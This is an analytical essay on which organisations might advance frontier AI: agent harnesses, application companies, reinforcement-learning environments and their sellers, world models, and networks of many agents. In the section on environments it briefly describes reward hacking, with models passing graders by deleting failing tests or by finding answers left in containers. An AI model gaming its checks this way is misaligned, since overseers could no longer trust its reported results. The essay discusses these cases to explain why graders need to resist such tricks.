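This is good evidence that a workflow can do something the model inside it can't do alone. But the puzzle divides naturally into a million similar moves, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve it. In accounting or scientific research, working out what the steps should be is a large part of the job. Counting votes is also harder when two good answers can use different words.

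### The gains that proponents report

Trivedy reports that LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent completed about 12 more of the benchmark's 89 tasks and moved from just outside the top 30 on the leaderboard into the top five. Besides the checks and the edit counter, the team gave the agent a map of its files and warnings about the time limit. They also adjusted how long the model reasoned at each stage. The agent scored only 53.9% with the highest reasoning setting throughout, because it kept running out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down.

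LangChain found these improvements by studying the agent's failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. The team did try to avoid changes that suited only one task.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Can Bölük (2026), a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding agent, describes a simpler experiment that changed only the tool models use to edit files. In one existing format, the *patch*, the model must describe its changes under strict rules. In another, it must reproduce the old text exactly before giving the new text. In Bölük's format, the harness labels every line with a short code, and the model refers to lines by their codes.

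Bölük planted simple bugs in files from a large web project and ran 16 models on 180 tasks, three times each. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 6.7% of the bugs with the patch format and 68.3% with the line codes. Most of that difference arose because the patch format suited this model badly, and Bölük says the format had hidden its real coding ability. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, reached 78.3%, 5 points better than Google's best attempt. The weakest models gained the most, so a better edit format might narrow the gap between models more than it raises the top score.

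Still, the benchmarking cost only about $300, and Bölük plausibly argues that contributors to open-source harnesses will do this kind of work. They use many different models and fix whatever problems they run into, while Anthropic has little reason to tune its harness for Grok, or OpenAI for Claude.

*Agent Harness Engineering* goes further, claiming that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. Proponents' own results can't establish this as a general rule, and some controlled comparisons have found almost no difference between harnesses.

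### Companies that know the trade

Some of the knowledge a job requires is in private records and in the heads of the people who do the work. A language model may have been trained on every accounting standard and still lack a landlord's other company name. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this gap to argue for application companies in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025. He expects model developers to produce something like a generally capable college student, and application companies to organise teams of these "students" into professionals in a particular trade by giving them private data, ways to act in the world and feedback on their work. *Agent Harness Engineering* similarly says of the right harness that "You can't download it", because it depends on an organisation's own history of failures.

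Local knowledge may stay valuable even if workflow design becomes automatic. Lee and colleagues review 26 methods for automatically improving compound systems, some of which rewrite the instructions while others also rearrange the components. Users have to supply example tasks and a measure of success. An accounting firm has thousands of past cases and knows which ones went wrong, but an AI researcher may lack both the cases and that knowledge, even with an excellent optimisation method.

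However, a model developer can hire accountants or buy the same records. Much of this knowledge also doesn't generalise, since learning about one client's landlord won't make an agent better at chemistry. To advance AI more broadly, an application company would have to discover something that works in other fields, such as a better way to catch errors in long tasks.

### Commercial value and frontier capability

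A product can be worth a lot of money without doing anything that AI couldn't do before. For example, a company that uses a two-year-old model to process invoices may save its customers millions without advancing frontier AI.

Several of the arguments above are mainly about commercial value. Liu was writing about the value people get from AI, and Latent.Space takes harnesses seriously partly because Cursor had reached a valuation of $50 billion. The venture capital firm a16z argues in *notes on ai apps in 2026* that models won't absorb the applications built on them, citing more than $1 billion of new revenue at coding start-ups in 2025. Jaffer makes both claims, but most of his article is about which industries will change and how companies should respond. The article gives some reason to expect application companies to make money, but very little to expect them to produce general AI.

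Technical work on compound systems can also create value by making existing abilities cheaper, which could matter a great deal to a business. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports three case studies in which compound systems performed about as well as single models, with up to 60% less delay and 71% lower cost.

Davidson, Zaharia, Trivedy, Bölük, Meyerson and their colleagues argue about capability, but their evidence doesn't show an outside company ahead of the model developers on a wide range of useful work. LangChain's agent reached the top five on one benchmark using OpenAI's model. Bölük's largest gains brought weak models closer to strong ones. Meyerson and colleagues went beyond what any single model could do, but on a puzzle that ordinary software solves easily.

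Application companies could also advance the frontier indirectly, if model developers adopt their inventions. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early signs of what frontier models will be able to do, and suggests that governments support work outside the top research groups. *Agent Harness Engineering* describes how this adoption might happen. Engineers find that a new component helps, it becomes a standard part of agent products, and developers train their next models to use it. The company that invented the component would have helped to advance the frontier, but its rivals would benefit from the invention too.

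## The view that learning from experience is the scarce input

Some researchers think the abilities that AI still lacks aren't in human writing, so a model would have to acquire them by trying things and seeing what happens. On this view, better harnesses and larger pretraining runs won't be enough, because a harness gets more out of what a model already knows and pretraining teaches it more of what people have written. If these researchers are right, the scarcest inputs are places for models to try things and reliable ways to tell what worked.

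### Why human text might not be enough

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. David Silver led DeepMind's research on AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, and Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019.

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in maths, coding and science. Imitation is also limited, because people can't write down theorems that nobody has discovered. Having a model write its own training text by a fixed procedure doesn't help for long, because the model soon outgrows the procedure. They want data that improves as the model does, and they think an agent's own attempts can provide it.

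Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It began with about 100,000 proofs mathematicians had written in a formal language that software can check. It then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using the software to check its work, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

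Much of the essay is about where rewards should come from. Suppose an AI assistant invents a cake recipe. An expert can read the recipe and score it, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and say whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton call the expert's score a "prejudgement", and they think it limits the assistant to ideas that the expert already appreciates. The eater's opinion is a *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. Other grounded rewards include exam results, energy use and the measured strength of a material.

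Silver and Sutton also want agents to keep learning. Today's models typically carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next, but the health assistant they imagine would follow one person's sleep, exercise and diet for months. It would predict how a suggestion might change the person's heart rate, make the suggestion, see what happened and correct its predictions.

The claim that human data is running out has the least support. Silver and Sutton write that progress from imitation is "demonstrably slowing" but give no measurements, and by one estimate GPT-4.5 had improved at least as much as expected for its size. The claim that imitation has a ceiling is more convincing, since AlphaProof went well beyond the proofs it started with. But AlphaProof had software that could reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and most work has no such check. Earlier RL systems mastered chess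 and many video games, but Silver and Sutton concede that these systems never progressed from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems.

Real-world rewards are often slower and easier to game. A new drug still needs trials, and Silver and Sutton suggest that the time this takes could naturally slow AI's self-improvement. An AI tutor rewarded for exam results might teach little except exam technique. They propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, but admit this can't guarantee good behaviour.

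Whether this favours organisations other than language model developers depends on where the experience comes from. AlphaProof needed software to check proofs and a lot of computation, and Google had both. An agent that looks for new materials might need a laboratory. A health assistant would need data from many people's devices, which favours companies with many users.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) cites reports that the company's first funding round was around $1 billion. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's approach as RL with no pretraining and no human data. The essay's argument does not require excluding human data, since AlphaProof started from human proofs. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is a closer precedent for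 the company's approach, but the rules and winning conditions of a board game can be written as a short program.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun argues separately that language models are the wrong kind of system. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). In April he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks they need world models that can predict the result of an imagined action.

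Such a model makes planning possible. A robot about to pick up a full glass could compare the likely results of several grips before it moves. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that in LeCun's original 2022 proposal, the world model also infers whatever the system can't currently observe. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun adds lasting memory, reasoning, and safety that comes from the design rather than later fine-tuning.

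LeCun doesn't think the language model recipe will work for video. Predicting the next word is manageable, but most of what happens in a video can't be predicted in detail, so a model that has to predict every pixel must invent much of the picture. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his alternative, the *Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (JEPA), which turns a video into an abstract representation and predicts changes in that representation, leaving out details that nobody could predict. A system watching traffic could predict that the car ahead will brake without predicting how every leaf beside the road will move.

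LeCun doesn't think data is scarce. He estimates that the internet's public text totals about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. The comparison is rough, because a byte of video and a byte of text don't carry the same amount of useful information, but it supports his point that text is only a small part of what a system could learn from. Like LeCun, Silver and Sutton want world models, but they think today's technology is already a good enough foundation and rewards should drive the learning.

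Critics answer that language models already contain world models of a kind. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks they understand the world to some extent. He cited Othello-GPT, a model that built an internal picture of the board after being trained on moves from the game Othello. *From Tokens to States* (2026) makes this argument formally. It defines a world model by its states, its actions and a rule for getting from one state to the next, and treats language models as a restricted special case. On this view, developers could relax the restrictions one at a time without starting again. This doesn't show that language models predict physical events well, but if it's right, existing developers have a gradual route to what AMI Labs wants to build.

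LeCun concedes that language models are getting very good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His criticism matters least for code, because an agent in a sandbox can try a change, run the tests and undo it. Predicting consequences matters more in a power plant. But he goes too far in saying that language models are useless with real sensor signals, given that general-purpose Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialist systems on a simulated robot test.

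AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and other companies that have a lot of data. If LeCun is right, the next large advance would probably come from outside today's leading developers. In March he gave no definite date for the company's first world model.

### How an environment trains a model

The RL that developers do today is more modest than either vision. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for an Epoch AI newsletter, written when 2026 budgets were still projections. The process they describe could work as follows for the 29 February billing bug.

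1. *The task.* The model receives the bug report and an instruction to fix the fault.
2. *The isolated computer.* Each attempt gets a fresh copy of the software as it stood before the repair, usually in a container, a sealed package with all the files and tools that the software needs.
3. *The grader.* When the model stops, a program runs the tests. It gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail.
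4. *Repeated attempts.* The model does the same task many times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
5. *The update.* An algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters.

Many environments are copies of commercial products. A model might look for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on an imitation of Airbnb, or calculate growth rates on an imitation Bloomberg terminal. The grader is simple when there is one right answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a seller may hire management consultants and designers to write a scoring guide for a slide presentation. Another model can then apply the guide. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that RL has worked best in fields where a program can check the answer, and that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved most in those fields.

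A consultant's scoring guide is still prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's definition, because no audience sees the slides. The environment also resets after each attempt, so the agent has nothing like the continuous experience they have in mind. Software tests are closer to a grounded reward, because the code has to run.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the model tries to fix the billing bug eight times and succeeds twice. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt with the others in the group. If *r* is the reward for an attempt, its weight in the update, or *advantage*, is

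*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference:

√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Each success therefore has a weight of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has a weight of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm makes the words and tool calls in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these weights. A rare success counts for more than a common one:

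| Successes out of 8 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weight |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every weight is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the task, although the developer has paid for all eight attempts.

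A task's difficulty therefore has to suit the particular model. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and a group of 64 will all fail 53% of the time. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so they keep needing harder tasks as models improve.

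The calculation also shows why a bad grader does so much harm. If one of the two successful attempts passed by deleting the failing test, it gets the same +1.73 as the one that fixed the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One described models that found the answer in later versions of the code, which the builder had left in the container by mistake.

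### Who makes the tasks and what they cost

Barber and Denain give these prices:

- a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000;
- a copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a very faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000;
- a contract often runs to six or seven figures a quarter;
- a product that the seller promises not to sell to anyone else costs four to five times as much.

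A training task can cost more to use than to buy. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, assumes that a developer runs 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), at $15 per million tokens. The compute then costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Mechanize concludes that developers shouldn't economise on tasks, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and $15 is probably well above what the compute costs a developer. At a third of that price, using the task five times would cost $800, which is still more than many tasks cost to buy.

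SemiAnalysis attributes much of the outsourcing to the amount of routine programming involved, such as rebuilding existing websites, which can take developers a long time. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, began as a recruitment company and now claims a network of more than five million experts. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how one of them, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, writes tasks after her day job. In one task, a model has to write the social history of a fictional pupil from interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information. Hundreds of people work on the project, and Kozak earns as much from 20 hours on it as from 40 hours of helping families.

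Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Earlier in the year, Mercor had bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

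Forbes values Surge AI at about $24 billion (NDTV, 2026, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). Smaller companies specialise in environments. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from investors including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Prime Intellect runs a hub for sharing environments and pays bounties for new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* presents the hub as a way to open frontier-level training to more people.

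Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that this figure covers much more than environments.

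### Whether the sellers direct progress

These companies have little say over the direction of AI development, despite their large revenues. Developers decide which skills to pay for, and sellers often don't know how their products are used. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to generate worked examples for a model to imitate.

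Developers can also change suppliers. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from developers across the industry, but Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and has since absorbed most of it, according to SemiAnalysis. Mercor and Surge have kept growing. Meta and Mercor seem to have managed without each other. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March and hadn't returned by late July, yet Mercor's half-year revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier.

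Some developers don't need a supplier. Barber and Denain found that these developers were building substantially more environments themselves, which saves the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. The developers also know more than most contractors about some kinds of work, such as AI research. Companies with a popular product, such as Cursor, can make tasks from what their users do.

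Models are starting to compete with the sellers too. ChinaTalk suggests that once a skill has spread, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make the environment as pay someone for it. Automation could also help with harder tasks, and a reader of Redwood Research's blog called it a plausible route to AI that improves itself. The obstacle is quality, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many useless website copies that people had made with model-written code. Model-written graders may also share the model's blind spots, although this matters less in fields like formal mathematics, where existing software can check the result.

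As a group, though, the sellers supply something developers have struggled to make enough of. Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, and their interviewees say that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Poor tasks can waste compute worth far more than the tasks themselves, so the sellers matter more than their small share of spending suggests. ChinaTalk attributes all the improvement between models that share a base, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from environments the developer bought rather than built.

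Sellers of environments probably affect the gap between developers more than they affect the frontier. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they then know the product works. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent this, since a seller can still use what it learned from its mistakes with one customer when it works for the next.

The owners of the software that environments imitate can help developers or refuse to cooperate. Salesforce, for example, knows its own product better than anyone who copies it. Barber and Denain describe a wave of partnerships between developers and product companies, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Amazon, by contrast, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

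Mercor wants to depend less on language model developers. It told investors that developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and that most of the rest would come from start-ups and large companies that want to test and train their own agents. Foody argues that such a company can post-train an open-weight model with a fraction of the resources that frontier work requires. Mercor would then help decide what many models learn without an order from OpenAI or Anthropic, though few of those models would be at the frontier.

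## The view that general AI could emerge from many organisations' systems

If thousands of companies train their own agents, as Mercor hopes, most of those agents will be narrower than a frontier model. Some researchers think the agents could still be general as a group. Just as an aircraft maker can design, build and sell a plane even though no single employee could do it all, specialised AI systems that pass work to one another might cover everything people want from general AI. In that case, the organisations that connect the systems could matter as much as those that train them.

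### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing range of services, such as translation, instead of a single artificial mind. A complex service can combine several specialised ones, and some providers can specialise in coordinating the others.

Drexler addresses tasks for which no service exists by treating the development of new services as a service itself. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. For example, if a city wanted a bridge-inspection system that nobody sold, development services would interpret the request, ask questions, suggest designs, build and test the system, and later improve it using the inspectors' feedback. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop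 slides, summarises the idea by saying that comprehensiveness in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the role that generality plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Drexler's argument is mainly about what form advanced AI will take, and one company could in principle run all the services. He also wrote most of the report before large language models became widely used. A single model can now translate, write code and analyse documents, so one product provides much of the generality. Coding agents are probably the closest thing so far to a service that develops services, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell two of the best known.

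### The patchwork scenario

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a version of this view that does involve many organisations. They want safety researchers to prepare for the possibility that AGI, a system able to do any task people routinely do, first appears as a "patchwork" of agents that are each less than general.

One example given for this view is the production of a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results. No single agent in the group could have produced the report. However, one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code would have the same abilities. The case for separate agents is stronger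 when the work needs something that can't easily be given to a single agent, such as a bank's private records or access to a laboratory.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and this demand supports many specialised agents. On this view, progress comes largely from better ways of routing each task to the right agent. They expect specialists to stay slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. However, a slight saving may not cover the cost of finding a specialist and checking its work.

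For this scenario to happen, agents need common protocols, so that one company's agent can use another company's tools or give tasks to its agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), and think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. Agents also need directories for finding each other, and either markets for buying skills or some way of cooperating without payment. Above all, using another agent has to be cheap and easy. If it stays expensive, there will be few connections between agents and general abilities will take longer to emerge.

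They propose identity and reputation systems mainly as safeguards, but buyers would need them too. Each agent would have an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner and a record of its past work. Before taking an important job, it might have to put down a deposit that it would lose for malicious or negligent behaviour. An automatic contract could release payment once the work passed a check. If simple code couldn't assess the work, another AI system would judge it.

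There might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI emerges. General abilities could accumulate slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator (a system that splits up tasks and assigns them). Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The network could still qualify if people did narrow jobs within it, provided the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

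Single models have improved a lot since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, so fewer tasks require a network. They noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes about half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

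### Which organisations would matter

The organisations that write the protocols would decide what agents can request from one another and how. Model developers already have a strong position because Anthropic published MCP and Google published A2A. A neutral standards body could limit their influence by taking over the protocols.

Marketplace operators would decide which agents a buyer sees first, keep the reputation records and settle disputes. Hugging Face already runs a site where people find and share models. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's have business customers, billing systems and access to many models, which would make it easier for them to run a market for agents.

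Orchestrating the agents might give an outside organisation its best chance of advancing the frontier directly, because a better way of assigning work could improve results from every agent in the network. Owners of websites and data could hold the network back by refusing access. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents, and barriers of this kind would keep a network sparse.

### What happens when agents work in groups

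Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and groups of agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group: independent agents whose answers were merged at the end, peers who debated, workers under an orchestrator, and a hybrid in which workers had an orchestrator but could also communicate with each other. The tools and instructions stayed the same, and each group shared a computing budget similar to the single agent's.

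The percentages for groups in this table are changes relative to the single agent's score:

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (orchestrator) |
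| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change was −0.3%, but the differences between tasks were very large. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted it. In a group, one agent researched the recipe and another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

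The financial result fits Tomašev and colleagues' example but supports only part of their argument. Kim and colleagues gave all the agents the same tools, and in the main experiment each group used a single model, so the gain came from dividing the work, not from combining different organisations' skills.

Groups of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This was the most robust finding, though the exact threshold is less certain. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, and the newest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old. If the pattern holds, groups will be useful only for a shrinking set of hard tasks as models improve.

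Many earlier reports of gains from using groups of agents came from unfair comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. In one of the audited studies, for example, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, but a simple majority vote over five separate answers, with no discussion, reached 74.7%.

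Other recent tests had similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require linking several facts, when both could use the same amount of reasoning. They expect groups to do better when a single agent makes poor use of a long input. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a 1.5-point advantage for a group, which could easily be due to chance.

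Results on long tasks are more encouraging. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that automatically organises a group of agents. The system raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three models, averaged over two runs.

### Why many small teams can beat one large one

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for groups of agents. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, which included writing formal proofs, speeding up code for graphics chips and finding security holes. Most of the experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or fixed roles, and an automatic checker scored every attempt.

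Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one task, which required formalising a mathematical proof, the best score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four.

They explain this with a formula for the best of *N* results, assuming that scores follow a bell curve:

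expected best score = *μ* + *σaₙ*

Here *μ* is the average score of one agent or team, *σ* is the standard deviation of its scores, and *aₙ* is the expected highest value in *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. On a machine learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

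- 100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

The teams get fewer chances at a lucky result, but their higher average more than makes up for it. The predicted advantage is 12.7%, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. A single team of 100 gets only one chance, so it needs a higher average to compete, but the average fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 to 100.

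At equal cost, teams of the small model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the eight tasks that allowed the comparison. An organisation without a frontier model could therefore sometimes match a much stronger model by organising cheap agents well. But these tasks all had a reliable automatic checker, which someone buying legal advice from an unfamiliar agent wouldn't have.

### Agents that share the same few models

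Agents from a hundred companies may look diverse but run on models from three or four developers. Those developers could then cut off much of the network's access to their models or change the price, and the agents might also make the same mistakes.

Correlated errors can quickly limit how much a group gains from adding agents. If every pair of agents has errors with correlation *ρ*, a standard statistical formula shows that averaging the estimates of *N* agents is about as accurate as averaging those of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to only 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents add independent evidence, and whether adding more would help or reach a limit.

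Mixing models is the natural remedy, but it hasn't helped much yet. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups of models on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than groups using only the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2.0 points higher, largely because of their stronger member.

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in shared models, because copies of one model are less likely to work against each other. A better reply is that agents with the same model can still have different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent sees the same material, discussion can't add information about the answer, although the extra computation may still help. A hospital's agent and a drug company's agent would each have records the other lacks, so their discussion could add information even if both ran on Claude.

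Agents with different information may not use it well. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with one open-weight model, each agent held part of the evidence needed to choose among four options. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing.

### The cost of coordination

Adding agents also adds conversations. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 100 agents form 4,950. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, compared with about 27 for groups with debate or an orchestrator and 44.3 for hybrids. They fitted this curve to the number of turns *T* for *n* agents:

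*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large group would more than triple the number of turns. The curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents, though this is extrapolated from average results for smaller groups. Groups with an orchestrator achieved about a third as many successes per token as single agents. On those averages, specialised agents would have to cost about a third as much per token as a single agent to break even.

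*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that token use grows with the square of the number of agents, while performance first rises and then falls. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested agents that must share a resource without exhausting it. As the population grew from 5 to 100, every existing method did worse, and by 50 agents all of them had almost collapsed. But the resource stayed the same size, so there was also less of it per agent.

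Most agents in a market don't need to talk to each other. Ten separate teams of ten agents contain 450 pairs, less than a tenth as many as one team of 100. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and argues that how they interact also matters. A simple rule can also replace a lot of negotiation. The method proposed in *Theory of Scene* divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents, and it held up better as the population grew. Prices might similarly replace negotiation in a real market.

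It is less clear who should organise the work. Kim and colleagues achieved their largest gain by using an orchestrator for financial analysis, but Wang and colleagues found that adding a manager made their teams perform worse. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent has to combine the parts of a financial report, whereas each agent looking for faster code can try a complete solution and share what it learns.

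Better models may not solve these problems by themselves. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested language models on tasks where agents have to gather resources, meet and build things together. The models scored about 6% at every difficulty level, and larger open-weight models weren't consistently better. The paper suggests that post-training may matter. If so, a network of many organisations' agents might first need environments for training models to cooperate, which model developers could build themselves or buy from companies like Mercor.

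## How much the harness adds when the model stays the same

Many of the reported gains from groups of agents shrank once a single agent had the same budget. The harness around a single agent needs a similar check, in which researchers keep the model and tasks the same, vary only the harness, and measure how much the score changes. If it changes as much as it does when they swap one leading model for another, an organisation that has never trained a model could advance the frontier with software alone.

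### The case for the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) makes the boldest claim for the harness, arguing that on long tasks it often affects the score more than the model does when models are about equally capable. When a tool fails, the harness determines whether and how soon the model gets an error message, and whether the agent can return to an earlier state. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the paper holds that it can't recover from a mistake the harness never reports.

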